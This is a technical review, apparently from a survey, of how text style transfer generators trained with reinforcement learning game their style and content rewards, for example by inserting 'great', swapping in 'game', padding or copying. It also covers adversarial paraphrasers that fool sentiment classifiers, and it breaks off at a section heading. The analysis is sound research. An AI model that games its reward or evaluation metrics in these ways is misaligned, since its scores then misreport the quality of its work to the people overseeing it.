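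In *DANCin SEQ2SEQ*, Wong (2017) trained a rewriter against a Naive Bayes spam filter, which combines a separate weight for each word and labelled 96.0% of held-out emails correctly. The rewriter initially reproduced its input. Wong then trained it with REINFORCE, rewarding it for the filter's probability of "not spam" and for similarity to the original email. Early in training, the rewriter made small edits, such as changing "smart spam control" to "enjoy internet control" and deleting "prize" from an announcement that the reader had won one.

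These edits usually raised the score without changing the filter's decision. In one case the probability of "not spam" rose from 0.00008 to 0.002, roughly 25 times higher but still far below one half. The email had started at log-odds of about −9.4, so even a word that added 5 would not have flipped the decision. With further training the rewriter often dropped the original message and produced strings of office vocabulary from Enron, the energy company whose emails make up the dataset. One output was "consulting hourahead calculation terminated agenda ebiz bro anderson anderson tiger fda". Wong reports that the filter's high confidence in such strings outweighed the penalty for losing the content. Every run ended in repetitive, nearly meaningless output within four passes through the data. Inserting a single word is a simpler form of this exploit, which works when the sentence is near the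 decision boundary or the word has a very large weight.

### "Game" and "phone"

In the Amazon experiments, the words with large weights included ordinary nouns. When Liu and colleagues trained a version of their second stage with a fixed style classifier, the model learned to replace nouns in the source with "game" or "phone". This version's transfer accuracy was 83.2, compared with 62.2 for the final system, whose classifier kept learning during training, and 43.0 for human rewrites. The two systems had similar BLEU scores, 29.0 for the version that swapped nouns and 30.1 for the final one.

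The training data explain why "game" was useful:

| Word | Uses in positive reviews | Uses in negative reviews | Approximate change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| game | 58 | 7,548 | 4.9 towards negative |
| phone | 8,947 | 2,742 | 1.2 towards positive |

The last column is the logarithm of the ratio between the two counts, which is roughly the weight a word-count classifier would learn, since the two collections are almost the same size. "Game" is about as strong as the invented "great", although it expresses no opinion. It predicts the label because of the imbalance between product types that Li and colleagues had found in the Amazon reviews.

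One positive review said "i made beef bolognese in the oven and it turned out wonderfully". To make it negative, the system changed "oven" to "game" and kept "wonderfully". It also changed "this one does the job i need it for" to "this game does the job i need it for". A reader would still take both as praise. To make a negative review positive, it changed "don t waste your time or money on these jeans" to "don t need your time or money on these phones".

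In its outputs for 500 positive reviews, the system used "game" 291 times. The word did not appear in the original reviews and appeared once in the human rewrites. The counts for "phone" fit the explanation less well. If the published table sorts both words the same way, "phone" appeared 190 times in outputs meant to be negative and 4 times in outputs meant to be positive, the reverse of what its training frequencies would suggest. Liu and colleagues do not discuss this, so the evidence for a biased cue comes mainly from "game".

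Other systems picked up the same cue to a lesser degree. On the same 500 reviews, B-GST (2019) used "game" 55 times and Tag&Gen (2020) used it 69 times. Liu and colleagues note that several earlier methods either rely on a fixed classifier or treat words with unbalanced frequencies as markers of style. Biased data can therefore cause the error without a style reward, although the version trained on the fixed classifier's score produced it four times as often as Tag&Gen.

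A swap that exploits the dataset differs from one that exploits a quirk of a particular network. The error of a classifier $C$ on an output $y$ can be split into two parts:

$$\varepsilon_C(y) = b(y) + u_C(y).$$

The term $b(y)$ is the error that classifiers trained on the same sentences tend to share, and $u_C(y)$ is the error specific to the design and training run of $C$. "Game" contributes to $b(y)$. The word does predict negative reviews in the Amazon data, so any classifier that learns those labels well should learn the association. A separately trained classifier based on BERT, a pretrained language model, also favored the noun-swapping version. The encoders of Subramanian and colleagues, which defeated their own adversary but not a newly trained one, are an example of $u_C(y)$.

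The inserted "great" also exploits an error that both classifiers share. The cue isn't biased, since the word is a real sign of praise, but the classifiers ignore how it fits into the sentence. The outputs raised the score of the convolutional classifier used in training and also passed the evaluation classifier, which had a different design (fastText, a simple model that averages word vectors). Reviewers rarely put a stray "great" in front of a complaint, so the training data had few examples from which either classifier could learn to discount it.

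Kassem and Saad (2024), in *Finding a Needle in the Adversarial Haystack*, provide further evidence that classifiers share many of their weaknesses. They trained a paraphraser to confuse one classifier and report that it also confused other classifiers for the same dataset. Replacing a classifier with another trained on the same sentences can remove $u_C(y)$ but leaves most of $b(y)$.

Gu and colleagues add a vocabulary reward to the classifier's score, using the 1,000 words with the highest TF-IDF at each level of intensity. TF-IDF is a statistic that is high for words that are frequent in a given text or collection and rare elsewhere. On a dataset like Amazon's, a list built this way could easily include "game" as a negative word. Their sentiment experiments use Yelp, where words are a more reliable guide to sentiment, but the reward cannot separate opinion words from topic words.

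### Following the gradient in a hidden representation

The same search can take place without training the generator against the classifier. Wang, Hua and Wan (2019), in *Controllable Unsupervised Text Attribute Transfer via Editing Entangled Latent Representation*, edit the hidden representation of each sentence separately. They objected that methods which model content and attribute separately give little control over the degree of transfer. Their encoder's vector $z$ holds content and style together, and a style classifier takes it as input. To transfer a sentence, the system keeps the encoder, decoder and classifier fixed and moves the vector along the classifier's gradient:

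$$z \leftarrow z - \omega\, \nabla_z L_C(z, s),$$

where $L_C(z,s)$ is the classifier's loss for the target style $s$ and $\omega$ is the step size. It repeats the step until the label flips, then decodes the result. Larger or more numerous steps produce a stronger change.

The loss contains no term for content, so the method relies on the vector staying near its starting point and on nearby vectors decoding to sentences with similar content. In *Gradient-guided Unsupervised Text Style Transfer via Contrastive Learning*, Fan, Li and Wei (2022) found that this often fails. In their tests, Wang and colleagues' method turned "always rude in their tone and always have shitty customer service" into a sentence that began "always good with their always chop and knowledgeable oatmeal". The result contains praise, but the subject has changed from rude staff to food. Fan and colleagues call this problem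 content migration.

They also describe a failure that cannot occur when the classifier receives the final text. The classifier labels the vector, while the reader gets the decoded sentence, and the two can disagree. A step may move the vector across the classifier's boundary even though the decoder still produces exactly the same words. Fan and colleagues call this case an attack on the classifier, and credit Wang and colleagues with having shown that gradient editing can turn into one. They measure a classifier's resistance by taking all the sentences that come out unchanged and computing the share whose label also stayed the same:

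$$\text{Suc} = \frac{\text{Keep}}{\text{Keep} + \text{Attack}}.$$

Very small steps would bring this ratio close to 1 for any classifier, so they compare classifiers at equal proportions of changed sentences.

Their repair for content drift changes how the autoencoder (the encoder and decoder together) learns its representation. For each sentence they search the opposite style's collection for the sentence with the most similar meaning, and keep the pair if the similarity exceeds a threshold. They also encode the same sentence twice with different random dropout, which gives two slightly different vectors. If $z_i^+$ is the partner of $z_i$ in either kind of pair, the additional loss is

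$$-\log \frac{\exp\left(\cos(z_i, z_i^+)/\tau\right)}{\sum_j \exp\left(\cos(z_i, z_j^+)/\tau\right)},$$

where the sum covers the partners of all sentences in the batch and $\tau$ sets how sharply the loss separates them. Training draws partners together and pushes other sentences apart. A complaint about service should then have praise of service as a neighbour, within reach of a short step.

To make the classifier harder to fool, Fan and colleagues replace the single style score with a siamese classifier, which measures how closely a vector's style resembles that of 10 labelled sentences with the target style and 10 without it. The gradient then has to move the vector towards many examples at once, whereas a small step might be enough to reach a weak spot in an ordinary classifier.

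| Version on Yelp | Transfer accuracy | Self-BLEU | BLEU against human rewrites | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues' method | 88.2 | 29.1 | 9.6 | 130.2 |
| With the siamese classifier | 89.3 | 28.9 | 9.8 | 122.5 |
| With the contrastive loss | 90.9 | 24.9 | 9.3 | 114.6 |
| With both | 91.0 | 34.5 | 12.2 | 100.8 |

The two changes together improved every measure, but at these settings neither raised self-BLEU by itself. The contrastive loss, which was meant to preserve content, lowered self-BLEU by about 4 points when used alone. Fan and colleagues also varied the step size and number of steps, and concluded from the resulting curves that the loss improves the balance between accuracy and content.

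Human raters gave the combined system 3.61 out of 5 for content on Yelp, up from 3.23, but on Amazon the rating rose only from 2.68 to 2.75. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that comparing a vector with other sentences can import irrelevant content from them. Their system turned "they were so helpful, kind, and reasonably priced" into "they were so gross, disgusting, but even beans", a negative sentence that mentions beans although the original does not.

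### The same search with the opposite intention

Security researchers look for such errors on purpose. *Mind the Style of Text!* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2021) defines an adversarial example as modified text that keeps its true label but is misclassified. An output that begins with a stray "great", which a style transfer researcher would count as exploitation, is a successful attack under this definition because it is still a complaint but the classifier labels it positive.

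Hsieh, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Sentence Generation with Gradient-based Perturbation*, attacked a Yelp sentiment classifier with almost the same procedure that Wang and colleagues proposed for style transfer in the same year. They encode a review, take one step along the gradient towards the opposite label, and decode:

$$z' = z - \epsilon\,\text{sign}\left(\nabla_z L_C(z, s)\right).$$

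The sign function makes every coordinate move by the same amount $\epsilon$. The edits were meant to leave human judgements of sentiment unchanged, but raters recognised the original sentiment in only 46.6% of the sampled outputs. One review praised a tire company's staff as friendly and knowledgeable. At a larger step size, the rewrite called them "pretty busy" and "not knowledgeable", so the sentiment did change, though the wording was clumsy. Hsieh and colleagues even list gradual control over the text's polarity among the method's advantages.

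They also sent the same outputs to Amazon Comprehend, a commercial sentiment service they had not targeted, and its accuracy fell from 77% to 61%. This is only weak evidence that the classifiers share a vulnerability, because if a rewrite really has changed from positive to negative, Comprehend is right to label it negative.

Attackers have also trained generators with rewards much like those used for style transfer. Kassem and Saad fine-tuned a paraphraser to maximize

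$$r(x, y) = 0.5\left(1 - p_C(s_x \mid y)\right) + 0.5\,\text{MI}(x, y),$$

where $s_x$ is the label of the source. MI, or mutual implication, averages the probability that the source implies the output and the probability that the output implies the source. With only two labels, $1 - p_C(s_x \mid y)$ is exactly $p_C(s \mid y)$, the classifier's probability for the other label. The first half of this reward is therefore a style reward, and the second half is a content reward. Kassem and Saad add a KL penalty, a cost for moving too far from the original paraphraser's output probabilities.

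*A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues, 2024) describes a paraphraser trained with REINFORCE against a sentiment classifier. Its reward was proportional to the drop in the classifier's confidence in the original label, but was zero if the output failed any of several checks. The output had to have an embedding similarity of at least 0.8 to the source, a language model had to classify it as acceptable English, and a third model had to estimate the probability that it contradicted the source at below 0.2.

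The paraphraser produced 48 candidates for each source sentence, and an attack succeeded if at least one passed the checks and fooled the classifier. With beam search, which keeps the most probable word sequences, training raised the success rate on film reviews from 14.5% to 85.5%. On average, 19.6 of the 48 candidates worked. These rates show how readily this kind of training finds classifier errors near a source sentence, but they are not comparable with transfer accuracy because only one of the 48 candidates had to work.

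Roth and colleagues list the tricks the paraphraser tried on a review saying that a film "fails to hit the entertainment bull's-eye". It appended a phone number, repeated "and" until it reached the length limit, switched a few words into French, and wrote "fails to fail to hit". It also framed the sentence with "although" and "nonetheless", which softened the classifier's prediction regardless of the true sentiment. The researchers had to add a rule against such linking phrases by trial and error, and another against very short outputs.

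Whether an edit that flips the classifier also flips the sentiment is a matter for human judgement, and the results vary widely:

| Attack | How it changes the text | Test data | Outputs that kept the original label for human judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* | Replaces words | Sentiment | 92.3% |
| Roth and colleagues | Trained paraphraser | Financial news | 59% |
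| Qi and colleagues | Rewrites in another style, such as that of the Bible or of tweets | Film reviews | 49.5% |
| Hsieh and colleagues | Gradient step on a hidden representation | Yelp reviews | 46.6% |

The studies used different datasets and instructions to judges, and Hsieh and colleagues sampled outputs at one step size whether or not the outputs had fooled the classifier. Still, Alzantot and colleagues fooled their sentiment classifier 97% of the time with word replacements chosen to keep the text similar in meaning and grammar, and these seldom changed the sentiment for a reader. Methods that rewrite the sentence more freely changed or obscured the sentiment in about half the cases. The share of genuine transfers can therefore vary widely even when transfer accuracy is high, and high accuracy is more suspect when the outputs stay very close to their sources.

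The intention does affect one part of Roth and colleagues' reward, the check for contradictions. Their paraphraser sometimes dropped "fails to" and wrote that the film "hit the entertainment bull's-eye". This is a failed attack because the sentence is now actually positive. It would be a correct output for a sentiment transfer system, but a style reward would be no higher for it than for an exploit with the same classifier score.

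## Rewards for preserving content, and how they are exploited in turn

A content reward $c(x, y)$ compares the output $y$ with the source $x$, which a style reward does not. With it, a generator can no longer earn full marks by giving every complaint the same cheerful answer. But the usual measures reach their maximum when the output is identical to the source:

$$c(x, y) \le c(x, x).$$

A model trained only on a content reward therefore scores best by copying the input, and one trained only on a style reward scores best by ignoring it. Developers train on both, hoping for something in between. The result depends on how the content reward scores small changes and how developers combine the two scores.

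### Four ways to score content

The simplest content term is the self-reconstruction loss, $-\log p_\theta(x \mid x, s_x)$, where $s_x$ is the source's own style. Because the output $y$ does not appear in it, this loss trains the generator to reproduce the source but never scores a transferred sentence. Pang and Gimpel note that the model can learn from it to preserve a sentence only by repeating it. They added a loss on 90,000 pairs of paraphrases so that training would include examples of the same content in different words. At nearly equal transfer accuracy on Yelp, this raised the similarity between output and source only from 0.719 to 0.734.

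*Unpaired Sentiment-to-Sentiment Translation* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2018) describes a system with two modules. One deletes the emotional words from a sentence, and the other uses what is left to write a new sentence with the requested sentiment. The deleting module learns from a reward that combines two scores for the output: its BLEU against the source and a classifier's confidence in its sentiment. On Yelp, the system reached a BLEU against the source of 22.5 and a transfer accuracy of 80.0%, compared with 1.2 and 93.2% for the method of Shen and colleagues. The two systems have different designs, so the reward may account for only part of the gap.

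BLEU counts only exact matches. If the source mentions a waiter, an output with "server" in that position scores the same as one with "dentist". *Beyond BLEU* (Wieting, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2019) argues that this makes BLEU both unfair and hard to train on. Many different outputs receive the same score, so the generator is not rewarded for partial improvements.

*Reinforcement Learning Based Text Style Transfer without Parallel Training Corpus* uses word mover's distance, which gives partial credit. Each sentence has a total weight of 1, spread over its words, and the distance is the lowest cost of moving the source's weight onto the output's words:

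$$\text{WMD}(x, y) = \min_{T \ge 0} \sum_{i,j} T_{ij}\, \lVert e(x_i) - e(y_j) \rVert, \qquad r_{\text{wmd}} = -\frac{\text{WMD}(x, y)}{L}.$$

Here $T_{ij}$ is the weight that moves from source word $i$ to output word $j$, $e$ gives a word's vector, and $L$ is the sequence length. The move from "waiter" to "server" should be shorter than the move from "waiter" to "dentist".

The distance ignores word order, so rearranging the source's words adds no penalty, which makes it a loose standard for preserving content. One of the system's printed outputs turned a complaint about bad fries, hard buns and a burger that "tasted like crap" into "Love you fries, burgers, always fun burger, authentic!" The output still mentions most of the food, but it makes no sense. Dividing by the length may cause another problem. If $L$ is the output's length, a distance of 1 adds a penalty of 0.10 in a ten-word output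 but only 0.05 in a twenty-word one, so the generator can reduce the penalty by padding.

Liu and colleagues used the cosine similarity of two sentence embeddings, multiplied by a length penalty. They took both parts from Wieting and colleagues, who designed them for machine translation, where the output is compared with a human translation. A sentence's embedding is the average of the vectors of its subword units (words or pieces of words). Wieting and colleagues trained these vectors on 16.8 million pairs of paraphrases, moving the embeddings of paraphrases closer together and those of other sentences further apart.

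A sentence written out twice has the same average vector as the sentence written once, so cosine similarity gives the repetition a perfect score. When Wieting and colleagues trained translation models on the cosine alone, the outputs grew long, often by repeating words. They then penalized outputs longer than the reference, and this favoured short ones. In the end they penalized any difference in length:

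$$P(x, y) = \exp\left(1 - \frac{\max(|x|, |y|)}{\min(|x|, |y|)}\right).$$

(Liu and colleagues print the fraction upside down, presumably by mistake. As printed, it would reward a difference in length.) Repetition remained a problem in translations from Turkish, the models' weakest language pair.

The reward uses $P(x, y)^{0.25}$, and the small exponent makes the penalty mild. The penalty, which was meant to stop runaway repetition, reduces the reward by 22% when an output is twice as long as its source. The reduction is under 3% when the generator adds one word to a nine-word source, and there is none when it replaces a word.

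Gu and colleagues' recent reward for a large language model matches each output token with the most similar source token and averages the similarities over the output tokens only, so the model can leave out half of the source without lowering its reward.

### Copying as the opposite extreme

An unchanged copy of the input also scores well on BLEU against human rewrites, which is supposed to be a fairer test. In Pang and Gimpel's comparison on Yelp, unchanged inputs scored 31.4 and the best system 22.5. *Enhancing Content Preservation in Text Style Transfer* (Lee, Tian and colleagues, 2021) reports 22.7 for a copy and 20.0 for its own system, the best of the five tested. Liu and colleagues found a larger gap on Amazon, where a copy scored 40.0 and the best system 30.1.

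People who rewrite a review keep much of its wording, and an unchanged copy contains all the wording they kept. A system that makes a different but equally good change loses points both for breaking up the source's phrases and for not matching the phrases the human chose. Formality was an exception in Liu and colleagues' results. On GYAFC, their system scored 46.3 and a copy scored 41.5, perhaps because having four human rewrites per sentence gives a good change more chances to match.

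The text an output is compared with matters more than the formula used to compare them. Sancheti and colleagues had paired data, so they could reward BLEU against the human rewrite, and the best possible output under that reward is the rewrite itself, including every change the person made. The Yelp crowdworkers' rewrites have a self-BLEU (BLEU against the source) of 22.5, so a generator that wrote like them would receive less than a quarter of the available reward if self-BLEU were the reward.

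### Why a word at the front costs so little

BLEU does not penalize all changes equally. Take the source sentence "just a frozen patty cooked like a home one" again. With its full stop it has 10 tokens, so it contains 10 single tokens, 9 pairs, 8 triples and 7 runs of four. Replacing "just" with "great" breaks one of each:

$$\text{BLEU} = \left(\frac{9}{10} \cdot \frac{8}{9} \cdot \frac{7}{8} \cdot \frac{6}{7}\right)^{1/4} = 0.6^{1/4} = 0.880.$$

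Replacing "frozen" with "great" makes a better sentence, but "frozen" is part of two pairs, three triples and three runs of four:

$$\text{BLEU} = \left(\frac{9}{10} \cdot \frac{7}{9} \cdot \frac{5}{8} \cdot \frac{4}{7}\right)^{1/4} = 0.25^{1/4} = 0.707.$$

Liu and colleagues report scores of 88.0 and 70.7 for two outputs that each change one word. The 17-point difference comes entirely from the position of the changed word.

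Inserting a word at the front breaks no sequence of the source at all. The output only gains one unmatched sequence of each length, and for a source of $n$ tokens the fractions cancel to

$$\text{BLEU} = \left(\frac{n-3}{n+1}\right)^{1/4}.$$

With $n = 12$, this gives 91.2, which again matches the published score for "great this was my first stop in looking for a wedding dress." The insertion lowers BLEU less when the sentence is longer. Inserting the same word in the middle of a 12-token sentence would lower BLEU to about 76.

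Embedding similarity has no such preference for the front, because an average ignores position. It still favours the smaller change of meaning:

| Source sentence | BLEU with "great" at the front | BLEU of a real rewrite | Similarity with "great" at the front | Similarity of a real rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stop for a wedding dress | 91.2 | 64.8 | 95.2 | 81.9 |
| Frozen patty | 88.0 | 70.7 | 94.6 | 88.5 |
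| Restaurant cheap with drink refills | 93.0 | 57.2 | 97.5 | 84.9 |

The trick scores higher than the rewrite on both measures in all three cases, by 17 to 36 points on BLEU and by 6 to 13 on embedding similarity. Switching from BLEU to embedding similarity therefore weakens the incentive to use the trick but does not reverse it.

Liu and colleagues tested the effect on training by building a second version of their system for Yelp, with BLEU in place of embedding similarity as the content reward:

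| Content reward | Transfer accuracy | Self-BLEU | Embedding similarity to source | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU with the source | 91.3 | 59.4 | 81.8 | 315 |
| Embedding similarity | 94.2 | 52.6 | 81.6 | 292 |

The BLEU reward raised self-BLEU by almost 7 points, but embedding similarity hardly changed, so the extra word overlap did not measurably improve meaning preservation. Accuracy and fluency were worse, training was less stable, and more outputs simply began with a strong word such as "great". Liu and colleagues attribute this to the pressure to keep the source's word sequences intact. The way BLEU is calculated supports their explanation, but they do not report how many more such outputs there were, and the comparison covers one dataset.

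### Sums, means and thresholds

Most systems combine their rewards in a weighted sum. *Reinforcement Learning Based Text Style Transfer without Parallel Training Corpus* gives style a weight of 1 and content and fluency 0.5 each, values chosen "heuristically". Such weights are hard to interpret, because a style probability lies between 0 and 1 while a negative distance or a log-probability has no fixed lower limit. Liu and colleagues noticed that higher automatic scores did not always mean better outputs, so they also read samples before choosing their weights. The weights they chose scored lower than others they had found.

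Xu and colleagues used a weighted harmonic mean of the style reward $r_s$ and the content reward $r_c$:

$$R = (1 + \beta^2)\,\frac{r_c\, r_s}{\beta^2 r_c + r_s} = \frac{1 + \beta^2}{\beta^2 / r_s + 1 / r_c}.$$

Luo, Li and colleagues (2019), in *A Dual Reinforcement Learning Framework for Unsupervised Text Style Transfer*, used the same formula, with a content reward based on how well a second model recovers the source from the output. Both groups set $\beta$ to 0.5, which gives content four times the weight of style, as the second form of the equation shows.

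Some invented scores illustrate the difference:

| Invented output | Style | Content | Sum | Harmonic mean, equal weights | Harmonic mean, $\beta = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content dropped | 0.99 | 0.05 | 1.04 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Copy of the source | 0.05 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| Honest rewrite | 0.85 | 0.75 | 1.60 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Word inserted at the front | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.90 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

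With equal weights, even the sum ranks the honest rewrite above both the copy and the output that drops the content. But the output that drops the content scores higher than the honest rewrite if style has more than 5 times the weight of content, and the copy does if content has more than 3.2 times the weight of style. Under the harmonic mean, the copy scores higher than the honest rewrite only when content has about 56 times the weight of style.

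The harmonic mean also concentrates training on whichever score is lower. At the copy's scores in the table, the equally weighted version is 400 times as sensitive to a change in the style score as to an equal change in the content score. The sum is equally sensitive to both, so it gives a generator that has learned to copy no extra incentive to stop.

Neither formula prevents the inserted-word exploit. The output with the inserted word scores higher than the honest rewrite on both style and content, so every rule that rises with both scores will rank it first, whatever the weights. To reverse the order, a developer has to change one of the scores or add another, as Liu and colleagues did with their fluency reward and discriminator.

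Against the two extremes, the harmonic mean works on real systems as well. Luo and colleagues compared earlier systems on Yelp by transfer accuracy and by BLEU against four human rewrites of each sentence:

| System | Accuracy | BLEU | Arithmetic mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval, from Li and colleagues | 96.0 | 2.9 | 49.5 | 5.7 |
| One decoder with style vectors, from Fu and colleagues | 8.7 | 42.3 | 25.5 | 14.4 |
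| Separate decoders, from Fu and colleagues | 50.2 | 27.9 | 39.1 | 35.9 |
| Luo and colleagues | 85.6 | 55.2 | 70.4 | 67.1 |

The harmonic mean ranks the retrieval system last, whereas the plain arithmetic mean, which I added, would rank it ahead of both of Fu and colleagues' systems.

A harmonic or geometric mean gives this protection only if it is computed for each sentence before averaging. Krishna and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a useless system for formality transfer, which copied its input 40% of the time and otherwise returned a random sentence in the target style. When they averaged accuracy, similarity and fluency separately over the test set and then took the geometric mean, this system scored 58.9, slightly ahead of two real systems at 58.7 and 58.5. When they instead multiplied the three scores for each sentence and then averaged the products, it scored 7.3, while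 the real systems scored 20.0 and 18.6. Xu and colleagues and Luo and colleagues compute their rewards for individual outputs, so a generator cannot gain by alternating between copying its input and returning unrelated sentences in the target style.

Pang and Gimpel used thresholds in a score for choosing between trained models. With accuracy $A$ and similarity $S$ as fractions, and perplexity $\text{PPL}$, it is

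$$\Big([100A - 63]_+ \cdot [100S - 71]_+ \cdot \min\big([97 - \text{PPL}]_+, [\text{PPL} + 37]_+\big)\Big)^{1/3},$$

where $[\cdot]_+$ replaces negative values with 0. A model that mostly copies scores zero because its accuracy is below 63%, and one with a similarity below 0.71 scores zero however accurate it is. The last factor is highest at a perplexity of 30, so suspiciously predictable text loses points too. Pang and Gimpel fitted the thresholds to human preferences between pairs of outputs, and the score agreed with annotators on 258 of 300 pairs.

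Developers can also apply the rewards one after the other. Sancheti and colleagues tried this for informal-to-formal rewriting, starting from a model with a BLEU of 26.3 and an accuracy of 77.4%. Adding both rewards at once barely changed the scores (25.9 and 77.2%). When they applied the rewards in sequence, the later reward largely undid the effect of the earlier one. Training on style first and content second gave 28.6 and 72.3%, and the reverse order gave 22.7 and 81.7%.

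### Masking the style words

Another approach is to make the content score ignore the words that the task requires the system to change. In *Evaluating Style Transfer for Text*, Mir, Felbo and colleagues (2019) train a logistic regression classifier to separate the two styles and build a lexicon from the words with the largest weights. They replace every lexicon word in the source and the output with the same placeholder before comparing the two.

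Take the invented complaint "the waiter was rude and the soup was cold", and suppose that the lexicon contains "rude", "cold", "polite", "warm" and "great":

| Invented output | BLEU with the source | BLEU after masking |
|---|---|---|
| great the waiter was rude and the soup was cold | 88.0 | 88.0 |
| the waiter was polite and the soup was warm | 43.2 | 100 |

Masking removes the honest rewrite's disadvantage, while the inserted word still adds a placeholder that the source does not have. The insertion therefore no longer wins on both scores, and the result depends on how they are weighted. In the earlier invented example, the classifier gave the insertion a style score of 0.88 and the honest rewrite 0.73. An equally weighted harmonic mean still puts the insertion slightly ahead, by 0.88 to 0.84, but with $\beta = 0.5$ the honest rewrite wins by 0.93 to 0.88.

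Mir and colleagues proposed masking for evaluation and did not train a generator on it. They tested it on the Yelp outputs of three systems. Human raters agreed more about content when they read masked sentences, with a kappa (a measure of agreement beyond chance) of 0.297 instead of 0.173. On masked text, word mover's distance had the strongest correlation with the ratings, at 0.483, against 0.429 for BLEU and 0.343 for averaged word vectors. These correlations are moderate, so a generator trained on any of the three measures would have plenty of room to raise its score without preserving content any better.

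Pang and Gimpel object that masking works on Yelp but not on harder data. One of their tasks is to convert between the prose of Charles Dickens and modern fiction, two collections with very different vocabularies. Many of the words that distinguish them are content words, and masking excludes these from the comparison too. The same would happen with the Amazon reviews if the lexicon included "game" and "phone". Changing "this phone works" to "this game works" would then leave the masked content score at its maximum.

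Mir and colleagues knew of the risk. They kept the lexicon small because they preferred missing some style words to masking content words, and they expected the two to be less clearly divided for styles such as formality.

Some words belong on both sides of the division. Lee and colleagues point out that "delicious" expresses praise but also implies that the subject is food. A masked comparison would accept "the soup was unhelpful" as a perfect match for "the soup was delicious". Their alternative is to reduce each word's influence by degrees. A style classifier assigns each word an attention weight $\alpha_t$, and the encoder multiplies the word's vector by $1 - \alpha_t$. If $z_x$ and $z_y$ are the resulting encodings of source and output, the content loss is

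$$L_{\text{content}} = \lVert z_x - z_y \rVert^2.$$

Removing this loss lowered self-BLEU on Yelp from 59.4 to 54.8 and accuracy from 91.3% to 87.2%. *Exploring Contextual Word-level Style Relevance for Unsupervised Style Transfer* also uses a pretrained classifier to score each word's relevance to the style. In both methods the content term depends on a style classifier, so a classifier that wrongly treats "game" as a style word can distort both the content and style scores.

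Other sentences contain no style words. Luo and colleagues give the example "The only thing I was offered was a free dessert!!!", a complaint with no negative words. There is no word in it for a lexicon to mask, and a rewrite that turns it into praise has to change words that the content reward protects.

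## Cycle consistency and back-translation

A content reward that compares an output with its source penalizes even the changes that the task requires. A round trip avoids comparing the two directly. The system turns a complaint into praise and back into a complaint, then measures how well the result matches the original. The rewrite can change any number of words as long as the system can recover the complaint from it, and nobody has to decide in advance which words count as content.

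Researchers have borrowed the name "back-translation" from machine translation and use it for procedures that work quite differently:

| Method | Route | Training target | What the round-trip loss trains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pivot translation | English to French and back, while rewriting | The real source sentence | Only the part that writes English |
| Cycle loss | Source to output and back to the source | The real source sentence | The return pass, and in some systems the outward pass too |
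| Iterative back-translation | Source to output and back to the source | The real source sentence | Only the return pass |

### A detour through French

*Style Transfer Through Back-Translation* (Prabhumoye et al., 2018) uses machine translation to weaken a sentence's style before rewriting it. The method relies on earlier evidence that translation blurs an author's traits while keeping the meaning.

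Take the invented complaint "the waiter was rude and the soup was cold" as the source $x$. An English–French system translates it into a French sentence, $x_f$. The encoder of a French–English system turns the French into vectors, $E(x_f)$, and a separate decoder for each style writes English from them. For a real sentence $x$ in style $s$, the loss is

$$L = -\log p_s(x \mid E(x_f)) - \lambda_c \log p_C(s \mid \hat{y}),$$

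where $p_s$ is the decoder for that style, $\hat{y}$ is what the decoder writes, and $p_C$ is a fixed style classifier. The weight $\lambda_c$ was 15. The complaint therefore trains the negative decoder to reproduce it from its French translation. To make the complaint positive, the system gives the same vectors to the positive decoder, which has learned only from translations of praise.

Gradients from both loss terms update the decoders, while the translation systems stay fixed. Training never converts the output back to the original style, so no part of the loss measures whether the positive version still mentions details from the original, such as the waiter and the soup.

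One example from Prabhumoye and colleagues is a comment on a US politician's Facebook page, "i thank you, rep. visclosky." The French translation keeps both the thanks and the name. The decoder for Republican style produces "i'm praying for you sir.", which has neither, so the content is lost after the translation step. On political comments, judges still preferred the method to Shen and colleagues' system for preserving meaning, by 39.6% to 14.6%, with the rest undecided. On sentiment, they preferred the older system for preserving meaning, by 35.9% to 23.2%, although the new one had higher transfer accuracy (87.2% against 80.4%). Prabhumoye and colleagues explain that the two terms of the loss compete.

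When Luo and colleagues later included the method in their Yelp comparison, it reached 95.4% accuracy but a BLEU of only 5.0 against four human rewrites. A follow-up, *Style Transfer Through Multilingual and Feedback-Based Back-Translation* (2018), added feedback that pushes the output towards the original sentence.

### The cycle loss

Dai and colleagues send the output $y$ back through the model, with the style $s_x$ of the source $x$ as the label. Their cycle loss is $-\log p_\theta(x \mid y, s_x)$.

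Suppose $y$ is "the waiter was polite and the soup was warm". The return pass can copy most of the words, but it has to predict "rude" from "polite" and "cold" from "warm". If it assigns probability 0.5 to each of these two words and 1 to every copied word, the loss is $2\log 2 = 1.39$. If $y$ is "great food and great service", it has to predict "waiter" and "soup" as well. With probability 0.05 for each of these four words and 1 for the rest, the loss is 12.0.

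The same reasoning holds for any generator. For sources $X$ and outputs $Y$, the average cycle loss has a lower limit,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[-\log p_\theta(X \mid Y, s_x)\right] \ge H(X \mid Y) = H(X) - I(X;Y),$$

where $H(X)$ measures how varied the sources are and $I(X;Y)$ measures how much the output reveals about its source. If a generator answers 1,000 equally likely complaints with the same cheerful sentence, the return pass can do no better than guess among them, and the loss cannot fall below $\log 1000 = 6.9$. If each complaint has its own answer, the loss can reach 0. The style reward could be the same in both cases.

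Dai and colleagues let the gradient of this loss pass through the output by feeding the generator's word probabilities, instead of the chosen words, into the return pass. Training can then adjust the outward pass to make the source easier to recover. With the version of their classifier that has an extra class for generated text, adding the loss raised BLEU against human rewrites from 8.7 to 20.3, but it also lowered transfer accuracy from 93.2% to 87.6% and raised perplexity from 40 to 50.

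Pang and Gimpel used a cycle loss that trains only the return pass, because the outward pass outputs discrete words, which block the gradient. On Yelp, it still raised the similarity between output and source from 0.719 to 0.770 at nearly the same accuracy. That gain was more than three times the gain from their loss on paraphrases. Judges comparing pairs of outputs for meaning preferred the version with the cycle loss in 25.4% of cases and the version without it in 1.5%, and called the rest ties. On Dickens's novels and modern fiction, similarity rose by about as much, but perplexity more than doubled, from 22.3 to 49.9.

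### Synthetic inputs and real targets

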